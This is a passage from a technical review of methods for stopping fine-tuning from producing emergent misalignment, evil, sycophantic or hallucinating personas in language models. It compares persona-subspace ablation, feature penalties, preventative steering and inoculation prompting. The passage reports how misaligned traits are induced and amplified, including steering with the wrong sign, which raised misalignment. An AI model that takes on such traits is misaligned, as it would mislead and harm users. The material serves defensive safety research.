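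*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes doing without this judgement. It assumes that an unwanted factor is unlikely under the original model. Pretraining did not teach the model to connect the task with a harmful persona, and safety training has suppressed that persona, so the factor should produce a larger gradient than the task does.

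Some measurements suggest that this signal could be hard to isolate. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, computed how far the first training step moves Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. A step on insecure code moved the model further than a step on the same code presented as teaching material, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the movement they shared. Relative to the size of the step, ordinary chat data moved the model even further in that direction than insecure code did.

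### Removing activations and removing gradients

A reader suggested that only the change in activations might matter, not the change in gradients, so Casademunt and colleagues tested each separately. In one variant, they removed the component along the unwanted directions from the activations but let the full gradient through. In the other, they removed it only from the gradient. Both variants used the same principal components as before.

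| Variant | Passed forward | Passed back | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | $Ph$ | $Pg'$ | Works | Works |
| Activations only | $Ph$ | $g'$ | Slightly worse than full method | No reduction |
| Gradients only | $h$ | $Pg'$ | Doesn't work | Most of the effect |

Qwen and Mistral gave opposite results, so the method seems to work for different reasons in each. A possible explanation is that ablation moves activations towards the trait when their component along the trait direction is negative, and so can push a model towards misalignment during training. In a follow-up test, the researchers steered with the average component during training. Subtracting it, as ablation does on average, helped in the model where changing activations had been enough, while adding it helped in the other. In both cases, they had to scale the component up three to five times to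 recover nearly the full effect.

If ablation pushes a model towards the trait during training, it resembles preventative steering, which adds the trait deliberately. Pushing the model away from the trait can do harm. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model away from its misalignment direction while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent in each of three training seeds. Steering with random directions of the same length did not raise the share above the unsteered level. A developer who ablates to zero therefore needs to know which side of zero the activations normally lie on, because that determines which way ablation pushes the model.

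### When the task itself is bad behaviour

Nadaf takes the directions from the original model, which avoids the need for a preliminary bad fine-tune. The model generates an answer under a neutral prompt. It is then run on that answer twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the same speaker as careful. Because the answer is identical both times, the difference in activations reflects only the description of the speaker. The main axes of these differences span a "persona subspace".

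Projecting this subspace out at every pass of fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5 per cent. This control is weaker than it appears, because a few random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space usually carry much less of the activation than a subspace the model uses. Nadaf did not run a control that removed the same amount of activation. The subspace also overlaps with Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis, but Nadaf ruled this out as the explanation, because removing the overlap before the projection still gave zero misaligned answers.

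Projection also eliminated the intended task: the model's score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that makes every answer well aligned must lower it. Even so, the model no longer did what it was trained to do, whereas Casademunt and colleagues' models still wrote vulnerable code. A model can write vulnerable code without representing a malicious author, but it may have to represent a reckless adviser to give reckless advice.

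The timing of the projection also made a large difference. When Nadaf fine-tuned normally and projected the subspace out only when running the finished model, the projection removed 36 per cent of the misalignment (95 per cent interval 17 to 52). *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) found a larger difference for another unwanted behaviour. Setting four features to zero in the finished model left the behaviour at 88 per cent, while fine-tuning with the identified features set to zero reduced it to 0 per cent. After training, the behaviour apparently depends on more than the direction that helped it form.

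### Penalising an increase instead of removing a concept

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, leave the unwanted features in place and penalise the model only when fine-tuning strengthens them. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features at layer 20 of 32. Like Wang and colleagues, they compared the original model with a misaligned one, here a copy fine-tuned on incorrect financial advice.

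Ustaomeroglu and Qu took the 250 features whose activity had increased most and the 250 whose activity had decreased most. They ran the same kind of steering test as Wang and colleagues on each feature, in both models and at a fixed strength. They then retested the best 80 or so, raising the steering strength as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10 per cent, and selected the 20 features with the strongest effects.

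Let $z_k$ be the activity of feature $k$ in the model under training and $z_k^0$ its activity in a frozen copy of the original, on the same token of the same text. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+}\max(0,\, z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-}\max(0,\, z_k^0 - z_k)^2\Big],$$

where $K^+$ holds the features that rise with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fall. If a feature in $K^+$ has activity 2 in the original, an activity of 1.5 costs nothing and an activity of 3 costs $\lambda$. The penalty never blocks a feature completely. If an extra unit of activity would lower the task loss by $s$, the two pressures balance at an excess of $s/2\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ shrinks the excess without eliminating it.

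After one pass through the 5,900 training examples, the model gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time without the penalty, 21 per cent at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 2.8 per cent at $\lambda = 100{,}000$. At the highest of these settings, however, 12 per cent of answers became incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one gave a better trade-off, cutting misalignment from 38 to 3 per cent with hardly any rise in incoherence. The penalty does not affect those later layers, so if they are trained they can change in ways that compensate for it.

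Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused the 20 financial features while fine-tuning on six other kinds of data, including bad health and legal advice and code with vulnerabilities. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, misalignment fell by 93 per cent on average, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the bad task dropped by only about 4 per cent in relative terms. Suppressing broad misalignment therefore need not stop a model from learning to give bad advice, at least when the defence only prevents features from growing. Nadaf's projection, by contrast, also removes whatever level of the concept the original model had.

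Their controls support the choice of features. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 that had shifted most reduced it only partly. The effect also weakened when they mixed up which features should not rise and which should not fall. When they added features one group at a time, misalignment dropped sharply at about 13 features, but the three added at that point did little by themselves. Suppressing misalignment seems to depend on penalising enough of the features together rather than on any single one.

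### Directions that don't transfer

The success of the financial features in other domains suggests that emergent misalignment has one common mechanism, but other experiments count against this. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a misalignment direction from a copy of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on insecure code and ablated it in another copy trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment increased, although ablating the medical copy's own direction reduced it. Drake and Eberstadt saw a similar failure in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been fine-tuned on medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from about 21 to 10 per cent, but ablating a direction from insecure code did not remove the behaviour.

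They also compared directions from four kinds of training data, after correcting for activations varying more along some axes than others. The cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.03 to 0.27. Directions from repeated training runs on insecure code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise between runs does not alone explain the low values.

BLOCK-EM's average could hide a failure on code, because the other five domains are all advice in prose, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* finds that such datasets produce similar directions. But if the six domains average a 93 per cent reduction, the reduction on code must be at least 58 per cent, because no domain can exceed 100. The difference in results more likely comes from how the directions and features were selected. A direction computed from the average effect of one dataset includes much that is specific to that dataset,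 whereas Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept only features that changed answers to general questions, and they used 20 of them. The tests also used different models, and nobody has run both kinds on the same one.

### Misalignment returns with more training

The BLOCK-EM results described so far all come from a single epoch of training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misalignment gradually returned even at high penalty strengths. At $\lambda = 3{,}000$ it reached about 32 per cent after two epochs, compared with 40 per cent for an unprotected model after one epoch. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so it was still restraining the 20 features when misalignment returned.

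Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations. One is that the features changed meaning during training, so the penalty no longer acted on the right thing. They think this is unlikely because the autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activations well, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature kept its meaning.

Misalignment returned even when the layers after the penalised one were frozen, so its return can't be explained entirely by those layers learning to restore it. In a further test, the researchers ran the original model alongside the relapsed one and replaced the relapsed model's activation at layer 20 with the original's for each token it generated. Misaligned answers fell to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2 per cent refusals. The later layers therefore can't produce the misalignment without something that reaches them through layer 20.

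The researchers favour the remaining explanation, that the penalty missed some relevant features and the model learned to use other features or directions at layer 20 with the same effect. A new search in the relapsed model found 20 features with an average steering effect of 14 points, compared with 24 for the original set. When the researchers added features from the relapsed model to the penalty, bringing the total to 100, misalignment stayed lower at every stage of longer training.

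This last test shows that penalising more features helps, but not that misalignment returned through the new features, because it had no control with 100 features from other sources. Penalising more features also reduced misalignment in their one-epoch experiments, where it made little difference which model the features came from when the sets were the same size. Beyond their three explanations, the blocked features could also have become more active on the general questions that reveal misalignment. They measured the penalty on the fine-tuning examples, so a value near zero shows only that those features stayed low on financial advice.

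Nadaf reports that misalignment did not return in a second epoch under his projection. But his model never learned the bad advice, so this result doesn't show whether removing a subspace would prevent misalignment for longer than penalising features does when the model still learns its task. Testing this would require further training of models like Casademunt and colleagues', which still write insecure code, and checking whether their answers to general questions get worse.

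## Adding the unwanted trait during fine-tuning

Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait to a model's activations during fine-tuning, whereas ablation and feature penalties try to keep it out. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) proposed the method on the reasoning that fine-tuning will shift the weights less towards the trait if steering already supplies it.

### The procedure

The developer starts with a named trait, such as "evil", and extracts its vector by the difference of means described earlier. Averaging over all the tokens of the model's answers gives a separate vector $v_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. During fine-tuning on the suspect data, the developer adds a fixed multiple of the vector to the residual stream at every token:

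$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + c\,v_\ell.$$

The later layers receive $\tilde h_\ell$ instead of $h_\ell$, and the weights otherwise train as usual. After training, the developer stops adding the vector, which removes its contribution to the trait. If the developer kept adding it, the model would still express the trait, because training has fitted the weights and the vector together to the bad data.

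Many of the experiments steer a single layer at or past the middle of the model, such as layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The strength $c$ usually multiplies the raw difference of means, whose length varies with the trait, layer and model. A strength of 3 can therefore shift the activations much more in one experiment than in another.

### How much of each trait it removes

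Chen and colleagues studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and reported that preventative steering suppressed these traits while largely preserving MMLU scores. Other groups have since used the same extraction procedure. They score a trait by having a language model grade, from 0 to 100, how strongly the trait appears in answers to questions designed to bring it out.

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of answers, one moderately evil and one intensely evil. After training on the moderate set, the model's evil score was 34.3 without a defence and 1.3 with preventative steering at strength 2. After the intense set, the scores were 91.7 and 33.3. Strengths of 3 or more removed nearly all of the trait but also kept the model from learning the harmless habit of writing in capitals. At strength 2, the evil score levelled off early and stayed level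 through three epochs, so the defence, unlike BLOCK-EM's penalty, did not wear off.

Sycophancy and hallucination have been harder to suppress. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that teaches one of these traits, which raised trait scores from 4–34 to 89–100. They then repeated the training with the vector added at one layer, at strengths up to 3. The table gives the trait scores at strength 3 and the range of MMLU scores across all strengths and both traits.

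| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.8 | 77.3 | 69.6–70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9 | 94.6 | 58.0–62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 76.4 | 70.0 | 74.7–76.2 |

MMLU scores changed little, by at most 2.1 points, as the steering strength varied for one model and trait. But most of the learned trait usually remained, and hallucination in Llama fell by no more than about 5 points. Each figure comes from a single run. Tang and colleagues chose layers for the 14-billion-parameter model by scaling up from those used in the 7-billion-parameter model, so other layers might have worked better.

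They also subtracted the vectors while the models were in use. This brought both traits below 6 in every model and kept coherence above 89, except that Llama's coherence fell to 40 when they steered against hallucination. These results come from the original models, which had never learned the traits, so although they look much better than those in the table, they don't show which method works better on a model that has learned them.

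### Learning facts without learning to invent them

In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared the two methods on the same training task. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased as 20 different question-and-answer conversations. They expected this to make the model hallucinate more, because stating a fact that its earlier training doesn't support resembles making one up. Hallucination did increase.

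Preventative steering and subtraction during use could both bring the hallucination score back to about 20, its level before training, but preventative steering preserved more of the facts the model had learned. The model answered about 6 per cent of reworded questions correctly before training and 93 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. It answered 79 per cent correctly with preventative steering at strength 1.25, and 37 per cent with subtraction, which needed a strength of 2. Subtraction also lowered MMLU scores substantially, while preventative steering left them intact.

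Chen and Arditi describe the side effects of preventative steering as minor, which is fair in comparison with subtraction, but the model still lost about 140 of the 930 facts it would otherwise have known. The loss did not show up in MMLU scores because MMLU tests knowledge the model had before fine-tuning, so a developer who checked only MMLU would miss it.

These experiments steered every layer, which may be why they suppressed hallucination much more fully than Tang and colleagues did by steering one layer. But the training data also differed. Tang and colleagues used data made to elicit hallucination, which probably pushes a model towards the trait more than a list of facts does. The steering strengths aren't comparable either, because the residual stream carries a vector added at one layer forward to all later layers. Chen and Arditi did not vary the number of layers while holding everything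 else fixed, so their follow-up can't separate the effect of the layers from that of the data.

Preventative steering was also tested on data that needed no defence. One dataset contained correct medical advice, and another contained answers that the model had generated itself, so training on it should change the model very little. The evil score was already close to zero and stayed there. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero, and MMLU scores changed negligibly. Preventative steering can therefore push a trait below its starting level. The drop in hallucination may not be pure gain, because a model could also achieve it by declining to answer whenever it is unsure, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, would not detect that.

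### Whether the direction and the sign matter

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested the method independently in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, taking the vector from a different source, a sparse autoencoder. In each of three Qwen3.5 base models, they chose the single autoencoder feature whose activity differed most between sycophantic and independent answers to the same 1,400 requests. They fine-tuned all the weights on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones, adding the feature's direction throughout. They then removed the added direction and tested the models on 400 prompts.

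In the largest, 35-billion-parameter model, adding the direction during fine-tuning at strength 5 lowered the share of sycophantic answers by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, a 62 per cent reduction. Subtracting modest amounts during training made the models more sycophantic, in line with Drake and Eberstadt's result for misalignment. Adding the direction has opposite effects in training and in use, so a developer who gets the sign wrong can make the problem worse.

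Random directions had little effect in the 2-billion-parameter model, but at higher strengths in the largest model they reduced sycophancy at least as much as the chosen feature did. Grant and colleagues' random vector, by contrast, gave almost no protection. In some models, strong steering in any direction may interfere with learning. Wang, Zou and Wu therefore measured the gap between adding and subtracting each direction at strengths of 1, 2 and 5. In every model, the average gap was wider for the sycophancy feature than for any of three random directions. This is better evidence that the feature itself matters than the largest reduction in sycophancy.

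### A comparison with other defences

Developers also have simpler ways to restrain fine-tuning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2026) tested several that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The defences are meant to prevent such answers to general questions, but when the model gives them to held-out questions from the training domain, they show that it learned the behaviour in its training data.

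Two of the defences keep the model close to the original. A KL penalty increases the loss as the model's predictions on the training text move away from the original model's. LDIFS penalises the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the trait to the training prompts, in this case "You are an evil, malicious assistant", and omits it after training.

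The other defences mix in harmless instruction-following examples, equal to 5 per cent of the training data. The simplest version picks them at random. Another ranks each candidate by

$$s = \frac{\bar{\mathcal L}_{\text{mis}} - \mathcal L_0}{\mathcal L_0 + \varepsilon},$$

where $\mathcal L_0$ is the original model's loss on the answer, $\bar{\mathcal L}_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ keeps very small losses from dominating. If the losses are 1 and 1.5 and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, $s$ is 0.5. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model would find hard to predict, so learning it should work against misalignment. Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so a refined version leaves them out. In a final variant, the original model writes the answers to randomly chosen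 prompts.

The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over the four datasets. Preventative steering used an "evil" vector at strength 5.

| Defence | 7B, general | 7B, training domain | 32B, general | 32B, training domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | – | – |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
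| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
| Random examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
| Selected examples | 2.3 | 36.4 | 11.3 | 41.5 |
| Selected, no refusals | 1.0 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 |
| Answers by original model | 2.4 | 37.2 | 5.1 | 42.9 |

Preventative steering removed the most misalignment in both models. It also reduced the smaller model's incoherent answers to general questions to 4 per cent, compared with 18 per cent without a defence. But the models learned much less from the training data, and the loss varied by subject. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate of misaligned answers fell only from 57 to 46 per cent on coding questions, but from 64 to 3 per cent in medicine and from 31 to 1 per cent in law.

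Casademunt and colleagues' results on code differed from Nadaf's on advice in the same way. Here the difference appears with one method and one model, which makes the tasks a more likely explanation. Few developers would mind that a model failed to learn harmful advice, but the failure shows that the defence blocks more than the spread of misalignment to other topics.

Weaker steering sometimes avoids the loss. At strength 1, steering cut general misalignment from medical data in the smaller model from 19.8 to 2.5 per cent, and the model still learned the bad medical advice in full. On legal data, the same strength left 9.5 per cent misalignment and blocked some of the learning. On code, 55 per cent of the answers to general questions became incoherent. The scoring can't count incoherent answers as misaligned, so the low misalignment rate for code (0.7 per cent) overstates how well the method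 worked. Each result comes from a single run, and a developer would have to find the right strength for each dataset.

Kaczér and colleagues prefer the selected examples without refusals, and the results on the larger model support that choice if the developer can use more data. When the added examples equalled 50 per cent of the training set, general misalignment fell to 0.3 per cent while misaligned answers in the training domain stayed at 41 per cent. Both results are better than those from preventative steering. Steering needs fewer resources, however, because extracting the vector took less than an hour on one processor and adding it during training takes almost no extra computation.

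### Harmless tasks, and an unexplained gain

Kaczér and colleagues also trained models on harmless tasks. In one, the arithmetic operators change meaning. For example, if plus and times swap places, 4 + 2 equals 8. With a KL penalty, the model learned none of the altered rules, scoring 0 to 1 per cent. With preventative steering, it scored 32 to 39 per cent, about the same as with no defence.

The model learned this task at strength 5, whereas Grant and colleagues found that strengths of 3 and above kept the same model from learning to write in capitals. The training data probably explain the difference, because the capitals appeared in the evil answers themselves, while the arithmetic examples contain nothing evil. A clean task is therefore an easier test than a developer faces when the same examples teach both good and bad habits.

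On FoQA, a set of reading questions in Faroese, the model did better when fine-tuned with the "evil" vector than without it. Faroese has about 70,000 speakers, and few models have been trained on much of it. The original model answered none of the questions correctly. Over five training runs per setting, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 40.7 per cent exact matches. Adding the vector raised the average to 42.5 per cent at strength 1, 45.1 at strength 2, 47.4 at strength 3 and 48.9 at strength 5. The standard deviations are about 1 point or less, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

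Kaczér and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest that the vector may act as a regulariser, which stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely. The KL penalty and inoculation prompting also raised the score, which fits this idea, but LDIFS, another regulariser, lowered it slightly in its one run. Steering with a random vector of the same length would test whether the gain has anything to do with evil. Until someone repeats the result on other models and datasets, it is weak evidence that preventative steering improves learning in general.

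Reinforcement learning gave the opposite result. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, with three runs per setting. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 66 to 91 per cent. They also trained the model with the "evil" vector added, then removed the vector before testing. Accuracy stayed at 66 per cent with the vector at strength 1 and fell to 38 per cent at strength 5. Training with inoculation prompting also raised it to 91 per cent.

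A likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning supplies the answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the steered model has to write them itself. If steering stops it from producing correct solutions, training has none to reinforce. The experiment used only one small model and an "evil" vector, and another trait's vector might do less harm. Still, success in supervised fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the method will work unchanged in reinforcement learning.

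### What the developer has to know beforehand

To extract a trait vector, somebody has to name the trait, write instructions for and against it, prepare questions that bring it out, and provide a judge that recognises it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) lists the need to know the unwanted behaviour in advance as a limitation of its technique. Preventative steering, which the paper regards as a variant that changes activations instead of prompts, has the same limitation.

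The developer does not have to predict which data will cause the trait. Kaczér and colleagues used one general "evil" vector against four datasets, including code whose flaws don't look malicious. But the developer does have to choose roughly the right trait, since Grant and colleagues' sycophancy vector barely defended against evil.

A trait that nobody anticipated therefore has no vector, and the model can learn it much as it would in ordinary fine-tuning. Developers may also miss it afterwards, because they are likely to test for the same traits that the defence covers. They could add vectors for many traits as a precaution, and Chen and Arditi's results on clean data lend this some support. But a single vector made their model lose facts, and Tang and colleagues found that steering also changed how often models refuse harmful requests. The side effects of several vectors might add up.

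Casademunt and colleagues' approach suggests another option, which is to train the model once without a defence, identify what changed, extract a vector for that change, and train again with the vector. This would work only for changes that somebody recognised as unwanted.

A limited search found no system card (a developer's report on a model's testing and safeguards) from 2025 or 2026 that describes preventative steering on a released model. Chen and Arditi did their follow-up in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, so at least one large developer knows the method, and it could be in use but unreported.

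## Why adding a trait can stop a model from learning it

The simple explanation of preventative steering is that the added vector supplies the trait, so training doesn't have to build it into the weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, and if the vector already makes evil answers likely, making the model itself more evil lowers the loss by less. The same reasoning applies to inoculation prompting, which uses a request for the trait instead of a vector. In a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that the request narrows the gap between how strongly the model shows the trait and how strongly the training data does, which reduces the pressure to learn it.

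Grant and colleagues compared inoculation and steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and concluded that they work differently. The simple explanation fits inoculation fairly well, but steering does more than supply the trait.

### A model that is already evil

In the main comparison, steering adds the "evil" vector at layer 20 with strength 2. Inoculation adds one of three prompts, chosen at random for each training example, before the user's message. One of these prompts ends with "Prioritize cruelty in your answers."

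Inoculation prevented about as much of the trait as steering did. After training on the moderately evil data, the evil score was 2.0 with inoculation and 1.3 with steering. After training on the intensely evil data, it was 31.6 with inoculation and 33.3 with steering. But the two differed when Grant and colleagues took a model that had already learned the trait from the intense data and trained it on the same data again. Compared with further training without a defence, steering lowered the score by 61.0 points and inoculation by 0.7. If the vector merely supplied the trait, we would not expect further training to remove the trait from the weights.

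Two results count against another possible explanation, that the model learns the trait but associates it with the vector or the prompt, and so doesn't show it once they are gone. If that were the case, any constant cue should work. But the random vector mentioned earlier gave almost no protection, and in a related experiment, prompts that state an irrelevant fact, such as the speed of light, left at least 92 per cent of the trait.

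These controls rule out an arbitrary cue, but association still plays some part. Grant and colleagues trained and tested their models with the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." When they tested with Qwen's default system prompt instead, the steered model's evil score dropped from 33.3 to 4.8 and the inoculated model's from 31.6 to 1.2, while the undefended model's fell by only 6.7 points. Most of the evil behaviour that the defences failed to prevent therefore depended on the system prompt used in training. A developer who tests with a different prompt could overrate either defence.

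### Why the push changes direction

To see what steering does to learning, Grant and colleagues measured the gradient along the trait vector. For the activation $h_t$ at token $t$, let

$$g_t = -\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h_t}, \qquad \bar C = \text{mean}_t\, \cos(g_t, v).$$

The vector $g_t$ is the change in the activation that would lower the loss fastest. Training on the data pushes the activations towards the trait if $\bar C$ is positive and away from it if $\bar C$ is negative. On the intense data before any training, $\bar C$ at layer 20 was 0.012 without a defence, −0.021 with steering and 0.002 with inoculation. Steering therefore reversed the push towards evil, while inoculation nearly cancelled it. The values are small because the gradient has thousands of dimensions and mostly points in other directions.

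The reversal follows from how the loss depends on the steering strength $c$. Since steering adds $c\,v$ at every token, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{dc} = \sum_t \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h_t}\cdot v = -\sum_t g_t \cdot v.$$

The push along $v$ is therefore the negative of the slope of the loss plotted against strength. Adding a little of the "evil" vector makes evil data easier to predict and so lowers the loss, but adding too much raises it again. The average cosine changes sign at a strength of about 0.56, so at strength 2 the activations are well past the point where they fit the data best, and training moves them back.

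In a toy model, let $p$ be the amount of the trait that the weights contribute and $c$ the amount that the steering vector adds. Suppose that $p = 0$ in the original model and that the data fit best when $p + c = 0.56$. Without steering, training raises $p$ to 0.56. With $c = 0.56$, $p$ stays at 0, which is the case the simple explanation describes. With $c = 2$, training lowers $p$ to −1.44, and $p$ stays there when the developer removes the vector.

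In the toy model, the final value of $p$ depends on the strength, not on where $p$ started. Real training came close to this result. At every strength that Grant and colleagues tried on both models, steering lowered the already evil model's evil score by nearly as much as it limited the rise in the original model's score, with the two amounts differing by at most 2.8 points. The activations also moved as expected. With no defence running, the undefended model's activations ended 5.7 units above the original model's along the "evil" direction, the inoculated model's ended 2.2 above, and the steered model's ended 7.0 below.

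This also explains why adding a random vector fails. Training then pushes the model against that vector, but the evil data push the model in a different direction, so the push towards evil isn't offset.

The steered model may also pick up the trait more easily in later training. By the end of training, $\bar C$ with the vector present had shrunk from −0.023 to −0.004, which suggests the activations had nearly settled. Without the vector, the same data pushed towards evil with a cosine of 0.031, up from 0.012 at the start. Further training on those data without the vector would probably bring the trait back, though this measurement doesn't show how quickly.

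### Removing the push and reversing it

A change in the gradient could accompany a defence without causing it. Grant and colleagues therefore altered the gradient directly, at every token and at the output of all 28 layers, during one epoch on the intense data. With $v$ scaled to length one and $s = g \cdot v$, they used three operations:

$$\text{remove: } g - s\,v, \qquad \text{force away: } g - (s + |s|)\,v, \qquad \text{force towards: } g - (s - |s|)\,v.$$

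The three operations set a component to zero, make it negative or make it positive, so 3 becomes 0, −3 or 3, and −2 becomes 0, −2 or 2. The first is gradient projection, applied here to the gradient of the activations. The table gives the evil scores with each defence.

| Defence | Gradient unchanged | Component removed | Forced away from evil | Forced towards evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 89.6 | 0.5 | 96.1 |
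| Preventative steering | 23.6 | 43.2 | 0.4 | 91.5 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 90.7 |

Removing the gradient's component along the vector did not protect the undefended model. This is the closest direct test of gradient projection on a trait, and it used a vector that defends well when the developer adds it to the activations. Removal also made steering less effective, because it removed the pressure away from evil that steering had created. The steered model still scored less than half as high as the undefended one, so part of steering's benefit must come from changes to the gradient in other directions. Inoculation was unaffected, so it can't work just by cancelling the push along this vector.

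Each score comes from one training run. Applying the same three operations along a random direction left the undefended model's score within 2 points of 90, but changed the defended models' scores by up to about 7 points. The 20-point rise under steering is much larger than these changes.

There are at least two reasons why removal could fail. The model may learn the trait through other directions, which is a problem of coverage. The activations can also still move along $v$, because training changes weights and not activations. Grant and colleagues derive the effect of a small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ as

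$$\Delta h_t \approx \eta \sum_{t'} J_t J_{t'}^{\top} g_{t'},$$

where the matrix $J_t$ records how $h_t$ responds to each weight up to that layer. Even if no $g_{t'}$ has a component along $v$, multiplying by $J_t J_{t'}^{\top}$ can produce one. Measuring how far the activations moved along $v$ in the models trained with removal would help to tell these explanations apart.

The negative result doesn't rule out every form of gradient projection. Casademunt and colleagues removed several directions only from the gradient and got most of the full method's benefit in one of their two models. They were trying to stop training on insecure code from causing misalignment elsewhere, whereas Grant and colleagues' training answers are themselves evil. When every training example shows the trait, the model can probably learn it through many directions, so blocking one leaves the others available.

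Forcing the activations' component along the "evil" direction to be negative works, but only briefly. After one epoch, the model's coherence with the defence removed was 82, compared with 89 for a model trained without it. In a three-epoch run, coherence fell to zero. The component went from about −23 to −860, while ordinary steering took it to −30 and held it there. Under steering, the pressure fades as the model learns activations that fit the data with the vector added. Forcing the sign applies the same pressure at every step, so the displacement keeps growing. Steering at strengths of 100 or more destroyed the model in much the same way.

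On harmless data, forcing the component towards evil produced an evil score of 97.7 by the end of the epoch, although coherence fell to about 48. Pushing along this direction is therefore enough to create the trait, even though blocking the push doesn't prevent it by itself. The highest score in this test was 1.0 with preventative steering and 73.6 with inoculation.

### How a prompt accounts for bad data

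Inoculation seems closer to what statisticians call explaining away: the prompt gives a reason for the evil answers, so training doesn't have to find one in the model's character. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this in terms of reward. Let $P_{\text{with}}$ and $P_{\text{without}}$ be the original model's probabilities of an answer with and without the inoculation prompt. The prompt's effect is

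$$A = \log \frac{P_{\text{with}}}{P_{\text{without}}}.$$

If training would otherwise have to account for a reward $r$, it now has to account for $r - \beta A$, where $\beta$ is a constant. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss plays the same role as this reward. If an evil answer has a probability of 1 per cent without the prompt and 50 per cent with it, its loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7, so the prompt already accounts for most of what the model would have learned from that answer.

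Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompts lower the loss on evil text, while steering often raises it. The contrast is clearest in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where both defences led to similar evil scores. Ten inoculation prompts lowered the average loss per token by 0.63, which makes a typical token almost twice as likely, while steering at strength 3 raised it by 0.39. After training, the evil score was 64.1 with the prompts and 62.5 with steering, compared with 92.6 without a defence. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering at strength 6 raised the loss by 3.7 and still lowered the evil score from 90.9 to 55.8. Steering can therefore reduce the evil score without making the evil text easier to predict.

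The difference in loss would explain why inoculation does so little for a model that is already evil. Such a model already predicts evil text well without the prompt, so adding the prompt can reduce the loss only slightly. Grant and colleagues tested this on models that had learned the trait less thoroughly, using one fixed prompt at a time. Compared with continued training without a defence, the prompts lowered the evil score by an average of 4.8 points in a model that had taken 439 steps on evil data, 8.7 points after 146 steps and 10.4 after 100. This trend fits the explanation, but the two shorter runs also used different random seeds, and nobody has shown that the lower loss causes the protection. Steering lowered the evil score to about 2 in all three models.

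Inoculation's protection also weakened as training went on. In a version of the experiment with the answers in capital letters, the model trained with the three-prompt defence still learned 9 per cent of the evil after one epoch and 35 per cent after three. Anthropic reports that training for more epochs sometimes makes inoculation less effective. If the prompt doesn't explain the data completely, some loss remains, and longer training gives the model more chances to learn from it.

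### Learning to write in capitals

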